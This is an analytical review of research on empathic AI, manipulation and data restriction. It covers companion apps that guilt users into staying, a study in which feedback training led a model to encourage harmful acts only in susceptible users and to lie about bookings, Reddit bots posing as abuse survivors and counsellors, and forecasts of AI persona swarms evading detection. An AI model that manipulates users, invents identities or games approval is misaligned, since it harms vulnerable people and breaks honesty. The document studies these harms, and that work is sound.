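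Criminals already find empathic-sounding bots useful. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to improve their tone, translate, or draft replies from the chat history. One survivor described being trained to give targets "emotional value". No interviewee reported an operation that had automated the whole friendship. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

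### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or fictional characters. Many earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases when people stay longer, so the moment a user tries to leave is commercially important. De Freitas and colleagues first examined three sets of chatbot conversations and found that people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of them, and more often in longer ones. A bot can use these goodbyes to detect that someone is about to leave.

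They then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to keep the user there. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

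The companies may not be responsible for all of this. On Character.AI, where 26.5% of the replies were manipulative, users write the characters. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,468 descriptions of these characters and users' Reddit posts, and found a strong interest in romantic role-play with characters who have power over the user. The person who wrote a character may have wanted a possessive boyfriend who won't let someone leave. But the simulated user in the audit hadn't asked for one, and the replies came after only four exchanges.

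De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, and people could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
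|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative line kept people longer than the polite farewell, but even the hint added less than a minute and a half on average. The hint worked by making people curious, and several of the other lines made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, about three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

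The most effective line, the hint, wasn't especially warm. It also drew the least backlash from readers, whose intention to quit was no higher than after a neutral farewell. An operator who dropped the clingy lines and kept the hint would lose little and get fewer complaints.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, so a long relationship wasn't necessary. But 15 minutes is far too short to test how guilt or loyalty might affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year. Staying in a chat is also a much smaller concession than changing a vote or sending money.

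Companion apps have since come under more pressure. Kieserman and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of them, and that Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18. They link both to wider worries about children, not to the findings about goodbyes.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot can become manipulative without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a simulation that started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. In each round, the model answered simulated users, another model predicted whether each user would give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and training made the kinds of answer predicted to get a thumbs up more likely.

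In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them and kept giving the others appropriate advice.

A little arithmetic shows why so few users are enough. If the sensible majority approves at rate a and the susceptible minority at rate b, the average approval is

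0.98a + 0.02b

If a model encouraged harm with every user, it would lose far more from the first term than it could gain from the second. But if it can tell the groups apart, it can raise b without lowering a, and training rewards that. The model told them apart using hints in each user's background, such as signs that the person was gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that this still worked when the background didn't say the user was gullible.

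This combines both dangers in the 2022 warning, because the model inferred something about the user and exploited their trust. It also resembles the fraudster in the previous section who starts with the most agreeable people on a list, but here the operator never asked for a profile or manipulation.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even at up to 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but not reliably. When the booking system failed in a travel-booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that the booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users, presumably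 because the tests rarely include the kind of user it targeted.

These results all come from small models that are now old, and from simulated users whose approval followed rules the researchers wrote. Real people may give a thumbs up for different reasons. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on the approval of human evaluators learned to mislead them about whether answers were correct. That study supports the general mechanism, but it didn't test whether a deployed chatbot would pick out vulnerable users.

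### Support or manipulation?

Empathic chatbots also help people. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial suggesting that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and studies linking chatbot use to less loneliness. Wenger and colleagues mention that a chatbot doesn't get tired of listening and is available to people who have nobody else to talk to. According to a survey that Festor and colleagues cite, a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support.

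Warmth is not manipulative in itself. A nurse who speaks kindly to a frightened patient may well get them to take their medicine, and few people would object. Similarly, a person who knows that an AI feels nothing and still finds its reply comforting hasn't been fooled about anything that matters to them, although some researchers consider any AI expression of empathy deceptive because there is no feeling behind it.

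Two tests distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence in most cases. There is reason to suspect manipulation if the influence would shrink once the person knew who was talking and what the operator wanted, or if it exploits a weakness, such as loneliness or the habit of being polite, to get the person to act against their own interests or stated wishes.

- **A therapy chatbot that says it is an AI** passes on both counts, provided that the advice is good.
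- **The romance scam** fails on both. The friend isn't a person, and the friendship exists to take the victim's money.
- **The hint at a goodbye** involves no false identity, but it works against a wish that the user has just expressed, and the user doesn't enjoy the extra time.
- **The therapy chatbot trained on approval** gives susceptible users what they want to hear, and they like it. It still fails, because approval in the moment isn't the same as someone's interests.

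Experiments can partly answer the first question. In the studies that changed only the label, some of the perceived empathy, but not most of it, depended on believing that a human wrote the reply. These studies didn't vary what people knew about the operator's purpose, which would probably matter more, since few people would feel comforted by a reply they knew was written to sell them cryptocurrency.

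Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long conversations in which a scammer befriends a victim, and ran three commercial content filters on them. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of the conversations, and every flag was a false alarm about a harmless message. One of the filters caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, but those contain threats and urgent demands, whereas the friendship stage of a romance scam contains mostly kind messages. The request for money comes later, usually from a different person.

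## Have bots and platforms used inferred traits to influence people?

Yes. Researchers at the University of Zurich inferred the traits of Reddit users and secretly had bots argue with them, and Meta and OpenAI now use people's chatbot conversations to choose which ads to show them. Documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe profiling for propaganda, which the company denies. Nothing published about these cases links them to an empathy dataset. There is also little evidence that using inferred traits made anyone easier to persuade. Only the Zurich team measured this, and its bots were about as persuasive without them.

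### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers ran 34 accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that persuade them. The accounts posed as ordinary members, and the researchers told neither the forum nor Reddit that language models were writing the comments.

The researchers have stayed anonymous. In their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they describe three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random:

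- **Generic.** The models saw only the post.
- **Personalised.** The models also had the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned.** A version of GPT-4o wrote these after extra training on older forum comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a language model picked the best. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

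| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human replies | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones. If the three groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 7 points worse to 9.5 points better, so the profiles may have helped a fair amount, made no difference or made the replies less effective. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts of each kind to reliably detect a true difference of 1.2 points, and they had about 160.

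The profiling was one of the most objectionable parts of the experiment, but the experiment was far too small to detect any realistic effect of profiling. The researchers also don't report how accurate the inferred traits were, so the models may have tailored some replies to traits the person didn't have. The result does show that bots on this forum could persuade people without a profile, which fits the laboratory studies in which personalisation added little.

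The community-aligned replies come closest to what the 2022 warning described, because they came from a model trained on a purpose-built collection of human conversation. That collection consisted of past comments from the forum, and the researchers mention no empathy dataset. The community-aligned replies did about half as well as the generic ones. The comparison is imperfect because the other two conditions used three different models, but the special training data evidently wasn't what made the bots persuasive.

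### How persuasive the bots really were

The bots' success rates were three to six times the human average, but that average covers every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones. Experienced members, who had earned at least 30 deltas, are a harder comparison. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 98% of these members, and the generic replies had a higher rate than 96%.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, but those rates cover only the 478 that weren't later deleted. If people who found the discussion unpleasant or unconvincing were more likely to delete their posts, the rates would overstate how persuasive the bots were. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole operation, a rate of 7.7%. That is still well above the human average but less than half the headline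 figure. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running, which may be why it covers fewer posts.

A delta is also weaker evidence of persuasion than a lasting change of opinion. People come to this forum to hear counterarguments, and they can award a delta for a good point that changes their view only slightly. Nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later.

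### Invented victims and experts

Besides adapting to their readers, the bots invented identities for themselves. The forum's moderators listed several in an account of the experiment published in April 2025 (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). One bot claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and gave details of what had happened to him at 15. Others posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder reports that another bot, in a discussion about banning paid surrogacy, claimed to have been a surrogate mother.

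Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each comment and checked samples of the labels. By their count, the bot claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal history, in 42.9% of the comments and referred to the identity of the person it was answering in 46.1%.

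The second figure probably overstates personal targeting, because a bot can mention a group without having profiled anyone. In one of Jaidka and Ahmed's published examples, the label is based on the word "teenagers" in a comment about teenagers in general, and in another on a mention of American tourists. They also emphasize that 93.3% of the comments contained disagreement, but the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view.

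The figure for invented identities is more troubling, because a language model has no profession or childhood. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the main concern about personalisation is no longer just who gets which message, but also "who appears to be speaking". A bot that infers that its reader is a veteran can claim to be one too. But the released comments aren't labelled by experimental condition, so outsiders can't test whether replies with invented identities earned more deltas, or whether the bots invented identities mainly when they had a profile.

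### How the university and Reddit responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-written comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, and that disclosing that they used AI would have made the study impossible. The moderators answered that they would have refused permission if asked, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum instead. They also said the researchers had switched from the value-based arguments the ethics committee had approved to personalised ones without asking it again.

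According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

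After the moderators complained, the university gave the project's leader a formal warning, but it described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about damage to the forum, since debate there depends on members trusting that they are talking to people.

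Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. Marketplace (2025) reports that they have since apologised and that Reddit is doing more to verify that its users are human.

The researchers write in their abstract that no forum member ever said they suspected the comments came from an AI. But by the time the moderators went public, Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

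### What the GoLaxy documents allege

The evidence on state-linked influence is much thinner. In *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson present an archive about GoLaxy, a company they describe as aligned with the Chinese state. Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security has published the documents online. According to the institute, the company harvests data, builds "precision profiles" of people and spreads AI-driven propaganda on a large scale. The alleged system pairs psychological profiles of its targets with AI-run personas that can talk to them.

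The New York Times reported on the documents in 2025. In a statement to the newspaper, GoLaxy denied building a bot network or profiling people psychologically.

The archive is good evidence that somebody described such a system, but weaker evidence that it worked as described, since a company's documents may include plans and promises to clients as well as records of what it did. Observers of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled voters from Facebook data, faced a similar problem. Goldstein and Benson's overview doesn't estimate how many people changed their minds or mention an empathy dataset. A company that harvests data about the people it targets would have little use for the personality scores of 75 Americans it isn't targeting.

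To measure the effect of such a campaign, researchers have to compare people who saw its messages with similar people who didn't. They have done this for Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, which relied on human staff. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

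### The forecast of AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues expect AI to remove the limits that held back the Russian operation. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

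The 2016 operation needed people to write posts, run accounts and decide what to try next. A swarm of thousands of personas could do this around the clock, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. The personas could also vary their behaviour enough to evade detectors that flag accounts for acting suspiciously alike.

Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to adapt messages to the culture and emotions of particular communities, but their central worry is false consensus, so their forecast doesn't depend mainly on profiling individuals. Suppose a woman reads in her gardening group, her local news forum and her old school's page that the election office can't be trusted. She may believe it because so many unconnected people seem to agree. The swarm could achieve this without writing any message for her, as long as each persona seemed like a plausible neighbour.

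Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts, earn money and moderate. They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on trusted news outlets. It is unclear whether the Russian operation failed to change opinions because it was expensive to run or because most people ignored it. This matters because AI solves the cost problem, but cheaper posts don't increase people's attention.

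### What the 2026 evidence adds

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates influence campaigns on a social network with up to 100,000 agents, some playing ordinary users and others running the campaign. When an ordinary user sees a campaign post, a language model assesses the encounter, and a fixed rule determines whether and how much the user's belief changes. The researchers then compare the result with a run that has no campaign. Several of the researchers, including Schroeder and Cha, also worked on the swarm forecast.

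The simulated users moved in the campaign's direction, but only as far as the researchers' rule allowed, so the size of the shift doesn't show how real people would react. Olejnik and colleagues say their measure doesn't estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more useful for studying how a campaign might spread and what traces it would leave for investigators.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. They were considering the case of a company that quietly biases its own chatbot. An obvious version of this had already happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

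After participants had used the assistant normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly gave some of them a version of it that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. This version raised the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other participants used the normal assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

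| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (not significant) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to how seldom the assistant had a chance to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end of the study.

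Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, however. If the hidden persuasion affected only the 60% who encountered it, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Basic income came up in around three to five of their conversations, yet the combined effect was about a sixth of that of a single open conversation. Passing remarks, even when repeated, seem to persuade much less than an argument about the subject.

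The assistant itself could persuade people. Earlier in the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it, and a version told to present social media favourably shifted their attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Part of that effect remained three weeks later.

These results are compatible with the success of the Reddit bots. The Zurich team hid who was speaking but argued openly, with people who had asked for arguments. In the hidden part of the later experiment, participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it was trying to change their minds, and most had come for help with something else. An influence bot on an ordinary social network is likely to meet many more people who came for something else than people who have asked for arguments.

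The experiment is good evidence against the idea that an assistant can easily steer its users' politics through asides. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because it tested one assistant on one fairly obscure issue, without a crowd of fake neighbours who all seemed to agree. It also didn't test inferred traits, since participants had stated their views on basic income in a survey. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues more generally in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, published in September 2026, that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence in the real world. The evidence so far supports him, but nobody has measured how a real swarm affects opinions.

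### Ads chosen from chatbot conversations

The largest documented use of personal conversations for influence is ordinary advertising. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and other content they see. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how OpenAI chooses them.

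| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | People who use Meta AI, in most regions | Adults on the Free and Go plans, where ads are available |
| What the company uses | Conversations with its AI, along with activity such as posts and likes | The current chat, general location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats, memory and reactions to ads |
| What it excludes | Conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and union membership, when choosing ads | Ads near sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics; all political ads |
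| What users can refuse | They can adjust ad and feed settings, but not keep these conversations out | They can turn off personalisation, or get rid of ads by paying or accepting lower limits |

Fortune (2025) points out that the only way to keep Meta AI conversations from influencing ads is not to use Meta AI. However, if someone uses it on WhatsApp and hasn't linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts, Meta doesn't use those conversations to personalise Facebook or Instagram. MacRumors (2025) reports that Meta's change didn't initially apply in the EU or the UK, and OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

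Turning off personalisation in ChatGPT doesn't stop OpenAI from using the current conversation to choose ads. Someone who asks about running shoes may still see an ad for them, but a question they asked last month about knee pain won't affect which ad they see. People can also delete their ad data, though OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days afterwards.

Meta says it doesn't use sensitive topics from AI conversations to show people ads, but it makes no such promise about posts and videos, which it also selects using those conversations. If a man tells Meta AI that he is losing faith in his party, Meta has said it won't show him an ad based on that remark, but not whether the remark could change the political posts in his feed. Meta's list of sensitive topics also doesn't mention moods or personality, so its stated exclusions don't clearly cover them, though this isn't evidence that Meta infers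 them for advertising.

### Are these companies inferring traits?

Most of what the companies describe is simpler than trait inference. Meta's example is a person who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. Meta could choose those ads without inferring the person's personality. Advertisers on ChatGPT can supply "context hints", OpenAI's term for descriptions of the conversations in which their product may be relevant. These hints also concern the topic of a conversation more than the user's personality.

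A conversation can also reveal when to approach someone with an ad. In its announcement of the test, OpenAI says that people often use ChatGPT when they are "working toward a decision", and that ads can help them find products at such moments. An airline advertising to someone who is comparing flights doesn't need to know their personality. As with the fraudster who picks agreeable targets, the advantage may come from choosing whom to approach and when.

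OpenAI infers some personal characteristics, mainly to withhold ads. It doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, and it estimates age partly from when people use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, prohibit ads in conversations that show grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

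To apply this rule, the system has to recognise that someone is grieving or lonely. Empathic Conversations raises concerns about a similar ability, though here it is used to protect people. A company with other intentions could use the same kind of system to find vulnerable people and sell to them. The rule also protects people only if the system detects their situation, and OpenAI considers whether they have disclosed it. A widower who talks about his wife's death shouldn't see an ad, but he probably could if he asks only how to cook for one person.

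OpenAI says that advertisers see neither conversations nor memories, and that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers. Users see a labelled ad below the reply, so they can tell that somebody is trying to sell them something. By the tests in the previous section, this is much easier to defend than a bot that hides its purpose. It would be harder to defend if advertisers could pay to have the answer itself recommend their products without a label.

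Neither company says in these documents how much more people buy when it uses their conversations to choose ads. They could measure this by switching the feature off for randomly chosen users and comparing their purchases with those of other users. Comparing people who turn personalisation off themselves with those who don't wouldn't be enough, because people who change their privacy settings may respond differently to ads anyway.

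### Ability, use and effect

| Case | Ability to infer traits | Use on real people | Measured benefit of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich bots | Five demographic and political traits; accuracy not reported | Documented, on one forum | 1.2 points, with a range from clear harm to clear benefit |
| GoLaxy | Psychological profiles, according to the allegations | Alleged and denied | None published |
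| AI swarms | Forecast, mostly for communities | None documented for a full swarm | None outside simulations |
| Meta's and OpenAI's ads | Interests and context; OpenAI also estimates age and detects vulnerability | Documented, on a very large scale | None published |

The Zurich team ran the smallest operation but produced the best measurements. Meta and OpenAI could measure the effect of personal information on millions of people, but they haven't published any results. They may have found that profiling works without publishing it, and they can earn money from differences far too small for the Zurich team to detect.

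The operators in the documented cases also had text written by the people their bots talked to, which is more useful than a dataset about strangers. The Zurich team read its targets' posts, and Meta and OpenAI have their users' conversations. There is no obvious way that withholding the Empathic Conversations dataset would have hindered any of them.

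## What does restricting or redacting a dataset achieve?

Restricting a dataset discourages casual misuse, creates a record of who holds the data and gives the people in it some protection. It can't recall copies, control models that people have already trained, or stop someone from collecting similar data. Collecting a dataset the size of Empathic Conversations would cost less than $10,000 in workers' pay. Redaction is effective at removing names but does a poor job of hiding people's traits.

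Restrictions also tend to loosen. Empathic Conversations was meant to require a signed agreement from every institution. Within a year, its creators were distributing the data through a competition website, and a file with the dataset's name later appeared online under a licence that allows almost any use.

### The plan and the promise to participants

Omitaomu and colleagues planned to release the dataset only on request, free of charge and for research. Researchers would state their intended use on a form, and their institutions would sign it. The form would be a standard data transfer agreement from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and federal research agencies. Recipients would not be allowed to pass the data on, and the team would keep a mailing list of everyone who had it.

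The stated purpose gives the makers grounds to refuse a request, and a record to cite if the recipient later uses the data for something else. The signature makes a university responsible, which is more useful than a promise from a student who may soon leave. The mailing list lets the makers contact everyone who holds the data, for instance to ask them to delete one participant's conversations.

These measures were stricter than required by the consent form, which stated that participants' answers would become part of a "publicly available research dataset" with nothing in it to identify them. The makers restricted access because they were worried about privacy and misuse. The form did limit the data's purpose, since it referred to academic research. That wording covers a public download for researchers, but not a company training a sales bot on the data.

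### From signed forms to a download

In February 2023, nine months after the paper, WASSA (2023) invited people on a public mailing list to join its competition on empathy and personality. The organisers released the training data the day the competition site opened on CodaLab.

According to *Towards More Accurate Prediction of Human Empathy and Emotion in Text* (Singh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers explicitly prohibited teams from using the data for anything except scientific or research purposes, and anyone using it had to cite the original paper. Singh and colleagues don't mention an institutional signature. The terms for the 2022 competition were similar, although its data came from the earlier project on news stories, not from Empathic Conversations. That data also included each writer's personality, age, gender, income, education and race.

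In the 2024 round, Giorgi and colleagues gave teams all 500 conversations and 1,000 essays as training material, along with personality scores, trait empathy and demographics. Each speaker also had an ID number, so teams could combine everything one person had written. The average participant wrote roughly 3,000 to 4,500 words, well above the 1,000 or so that earlier personality research on social media needed.

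The restriction on purpose therefore remained, but the institution's signature was apparently no longer required. This is understandable, because a contest with a seven-week training period can't wait for university lawyers, and the contests produced most of the evidence on how well these models work. But the makers had relied on "clear requirements" to reduce the risk, and people can more easily ignore a condition they accept by downloading a file than one their employer has signed.

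### The copy on Hugging Face

A later release is harder to interpret. In June 2024, an account called codesj posted on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, a file named after Omitaomu and colleagues' dataset. The listing gives the licence as MIT, which was written for software and lets anyone use, change, redistribute or sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice.

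This was probably not a leak, because João Sedoc or his lab very likely posted the file, and the makers of a dataset may loosen their own terms. Sedoc is the dataset paper's corresponding author and the person to email for access. The Hugging Face account has the display name "Sermo Lab", and Sedoc uploaded one of its models under his full name. A user called jeichstaedt, apparently the co-author Johannes Eichstaedt, also appears on the profile.

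The file's contents matter more than who posted it. It has about 1,000 rows, which matches the 1,000 essays or the 1,000 ratings that partners gave each other, but not the 5,821 labelled turns. Hugging Face tags it as both text and tabular data, so it probably has numbers alongside the text. Those could be only the empathy and distress scores, or also personality and income. Neither the listing nor the profile names the columns, so we can't conclude that the trait data was released under an MIT licence. The file was online in late 2024, when the profile showed 16 downloads, and may have been removed since.

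If the file holds only essays and empathy scores, it adds little to what researchers had already released from the earlier project. If it includes the traits, for a time anyone could download data that the 2022 plan reserved for institutions that had signed. The MIT licence would also be hard to reconcile with the consent form, because it allows commercial use and participants had agreed to academic research, though whoever chose it may just have been careless. Either way, copies people had already downloaded would remain after the listing was deleted.

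### Models and copies lose their conditions

The same account also hosts Sedoc's *empathic-concern*, a version of RoBERTa posted in November 2021 and fine-tuned on the earlier essays. Given a text, the model returns a single number. Its listing shows no licence. Spark NLP's *English empathic_concern_pipeline pipeline RoBertaForSequenceClassification from codesj* (2024) is a copy of the model, repackaged in September 2024 for a text-analysis software library. It is a 431-megabyte download labelled "Open Source", which does not name a specific licence.

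Another free model, Hugging Face's *roberta base empathy*, comes from the 2022 competition. Its predictions of empathy and distress correlated with the writers' own scores at 0.417 on average. By the formula used earlier, it would place about 64% of writers in the correct half.

The two models illustrate how restricting a dataset can leave the models trained on it unrestricted. Neither was trained on Empathic Conversations, so they are not evidence that anyone broke its conditions. But a person who downloads a model gets the ability it learned from its dataset, without filling in a form or finding out that the dataset had conditions. The dataset's makers could extend the agreement to trained models, as some data agreements do, but they would then have to track the models as well as the files.

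Conditions also disappear when people copy a dataset from one catalogue to another. For example, Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "empathetic_dialogues"* lists the licence for EmpatheticDialogues as Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0, which allows free reuse with credit but not for commercial purposes. TensorFlow's *empathetic_dialogues*, a page in the catalogue of a popular machine-learning toolkit, loads the dataset from Hugging Face and has the same number of rows, but lists "No known license".

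A German library catalogue's record for *EmpatheticDialogues* (Wang, Shen and Lim, 2024) shows no licence either, and it lists those three as authors instead of the people who made the dataset. Hugging Face also has what appears to be a French version. The description that lbourdois (2022) proposed for it in *Create README.md* gave the language and the type of task but no licence.

Careful researchers can still find the right licence terms. *MASCOT* (2026), which uses EmpatheticDialogues as its main dataset for a system of companion chatbots, correctly describes the dataset as non-commercial. Someone who starts from the TensorFlow catalogue could easily miss this restriction.

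*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were missing, and more than half of those listed were wrong.

Even if a licence stays attached to copies of a dataset, it may not cover the misuse people worry about. A non-commercial licence forbids a company from using EmpatheticDialogues to build a charming sales bot, but it may not stop a government agency from building a propaganda bot, because that use isn't obviously commercial. A romance scammer's use is commercial, but a scammer is unlikely to follow the licence.

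### What happened to other restricted datasets

myPersonality was a Facebook app that researchers at the University of Cambridge used to collect personality data. Millions of people took its tests, and about half of them also shared data from their Facebook profiles. The team removed names and shared the data with registered collaborators, more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions.

In *Huge new Facebook data leak exposed intimate details of 3m users* (2018), New Scientist reported that a working username and password had been on GitHub, a public website for computer code, for about four years. Anyone who searched for the login could have accessed the data. A lecturer had given it to students for a course project, and they had published it with their code.

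The rules themselves were reasonable. The weak point was the number of people who had to follow them. Suppose each holder has a chance p of exposing the data, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 13% with 14 holders, the number of teams in the 2024 competition, and about 94% with 280. Real holders aren't equally careful or fully independent, but the formula shows why a dataset with hundreds of approved users is only nominally restricted. Halving the number of holders reduces the chance about as much as halving p.

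The myPersonality team stopped sharing its data in 2018, but models trained on that data remained in use. In 2024, Giorgi and colleagues used one of these models, trained on Facebook data, as their personality baseline. This was an ordinary research use, and the model performed badly on their data.

According to New Scientist, the myPersonality team refused Cambridge Analytica's request for its data, so in this case the restriction worked. The firm then obtained data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university as the team. Kogan built a new app, and about 270,000 people took its personality test. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

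Facebook's rules prohibited Kogan from passing this data on. When the company learned in 2015 that he had, it demanded that everyone involved delete the data and accepted their assurances that they had done so. In March 2018, the New York Times reported that copies still existed.

A restriction based on academic credentials would not have stopped Kogan, who had them. Refusing access to one dataset also didn't protect people from someone who could build another. The refusal probably delayed the firm and cost it money, but it also meant that many more people had their data taken.

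Withdrawing a dataset after release works poorly. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that cite three datasets containing images of people. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, two of the three, had taken them down in 2019 after criticism, but copies and modified versions remained available and researchers kept publishing work based on them. Some researchers may not have known about the withdrawal, since a modified version often has a new name and its own download page.

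These cases involve millions of people or widely used image collections, whereas Empathic Conversations covers 75 people and has a specialist audience. Withdrawing it might work better because fewer people will want to copy it, but fewer people will also be watching for misuse.

### Whom a restriction stops

A research-only condition has the most effect on people who intend to obey the rules. A marketing company with a legal department will probably avoid data that it can't lawfully use in a product, and a student who wants to build a persuasion bot for fun may give up when asked to fill in a form. A scammer has no institution to sign the form, but can use a general-purpose chatbot instead. The condition has the least effect on an approved researcher who later breaks it.

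Even then, the makers can refuse further data, complain to the university or sue for breach of contract, but they first have to find out about the misuse, which is difficult. They can recognise a leaked file, and they can tell who leaked it if they put a slightly different invented participant into each copy. But if someone trains a bot on the file, the bot's replies usually don't show where its style came from.

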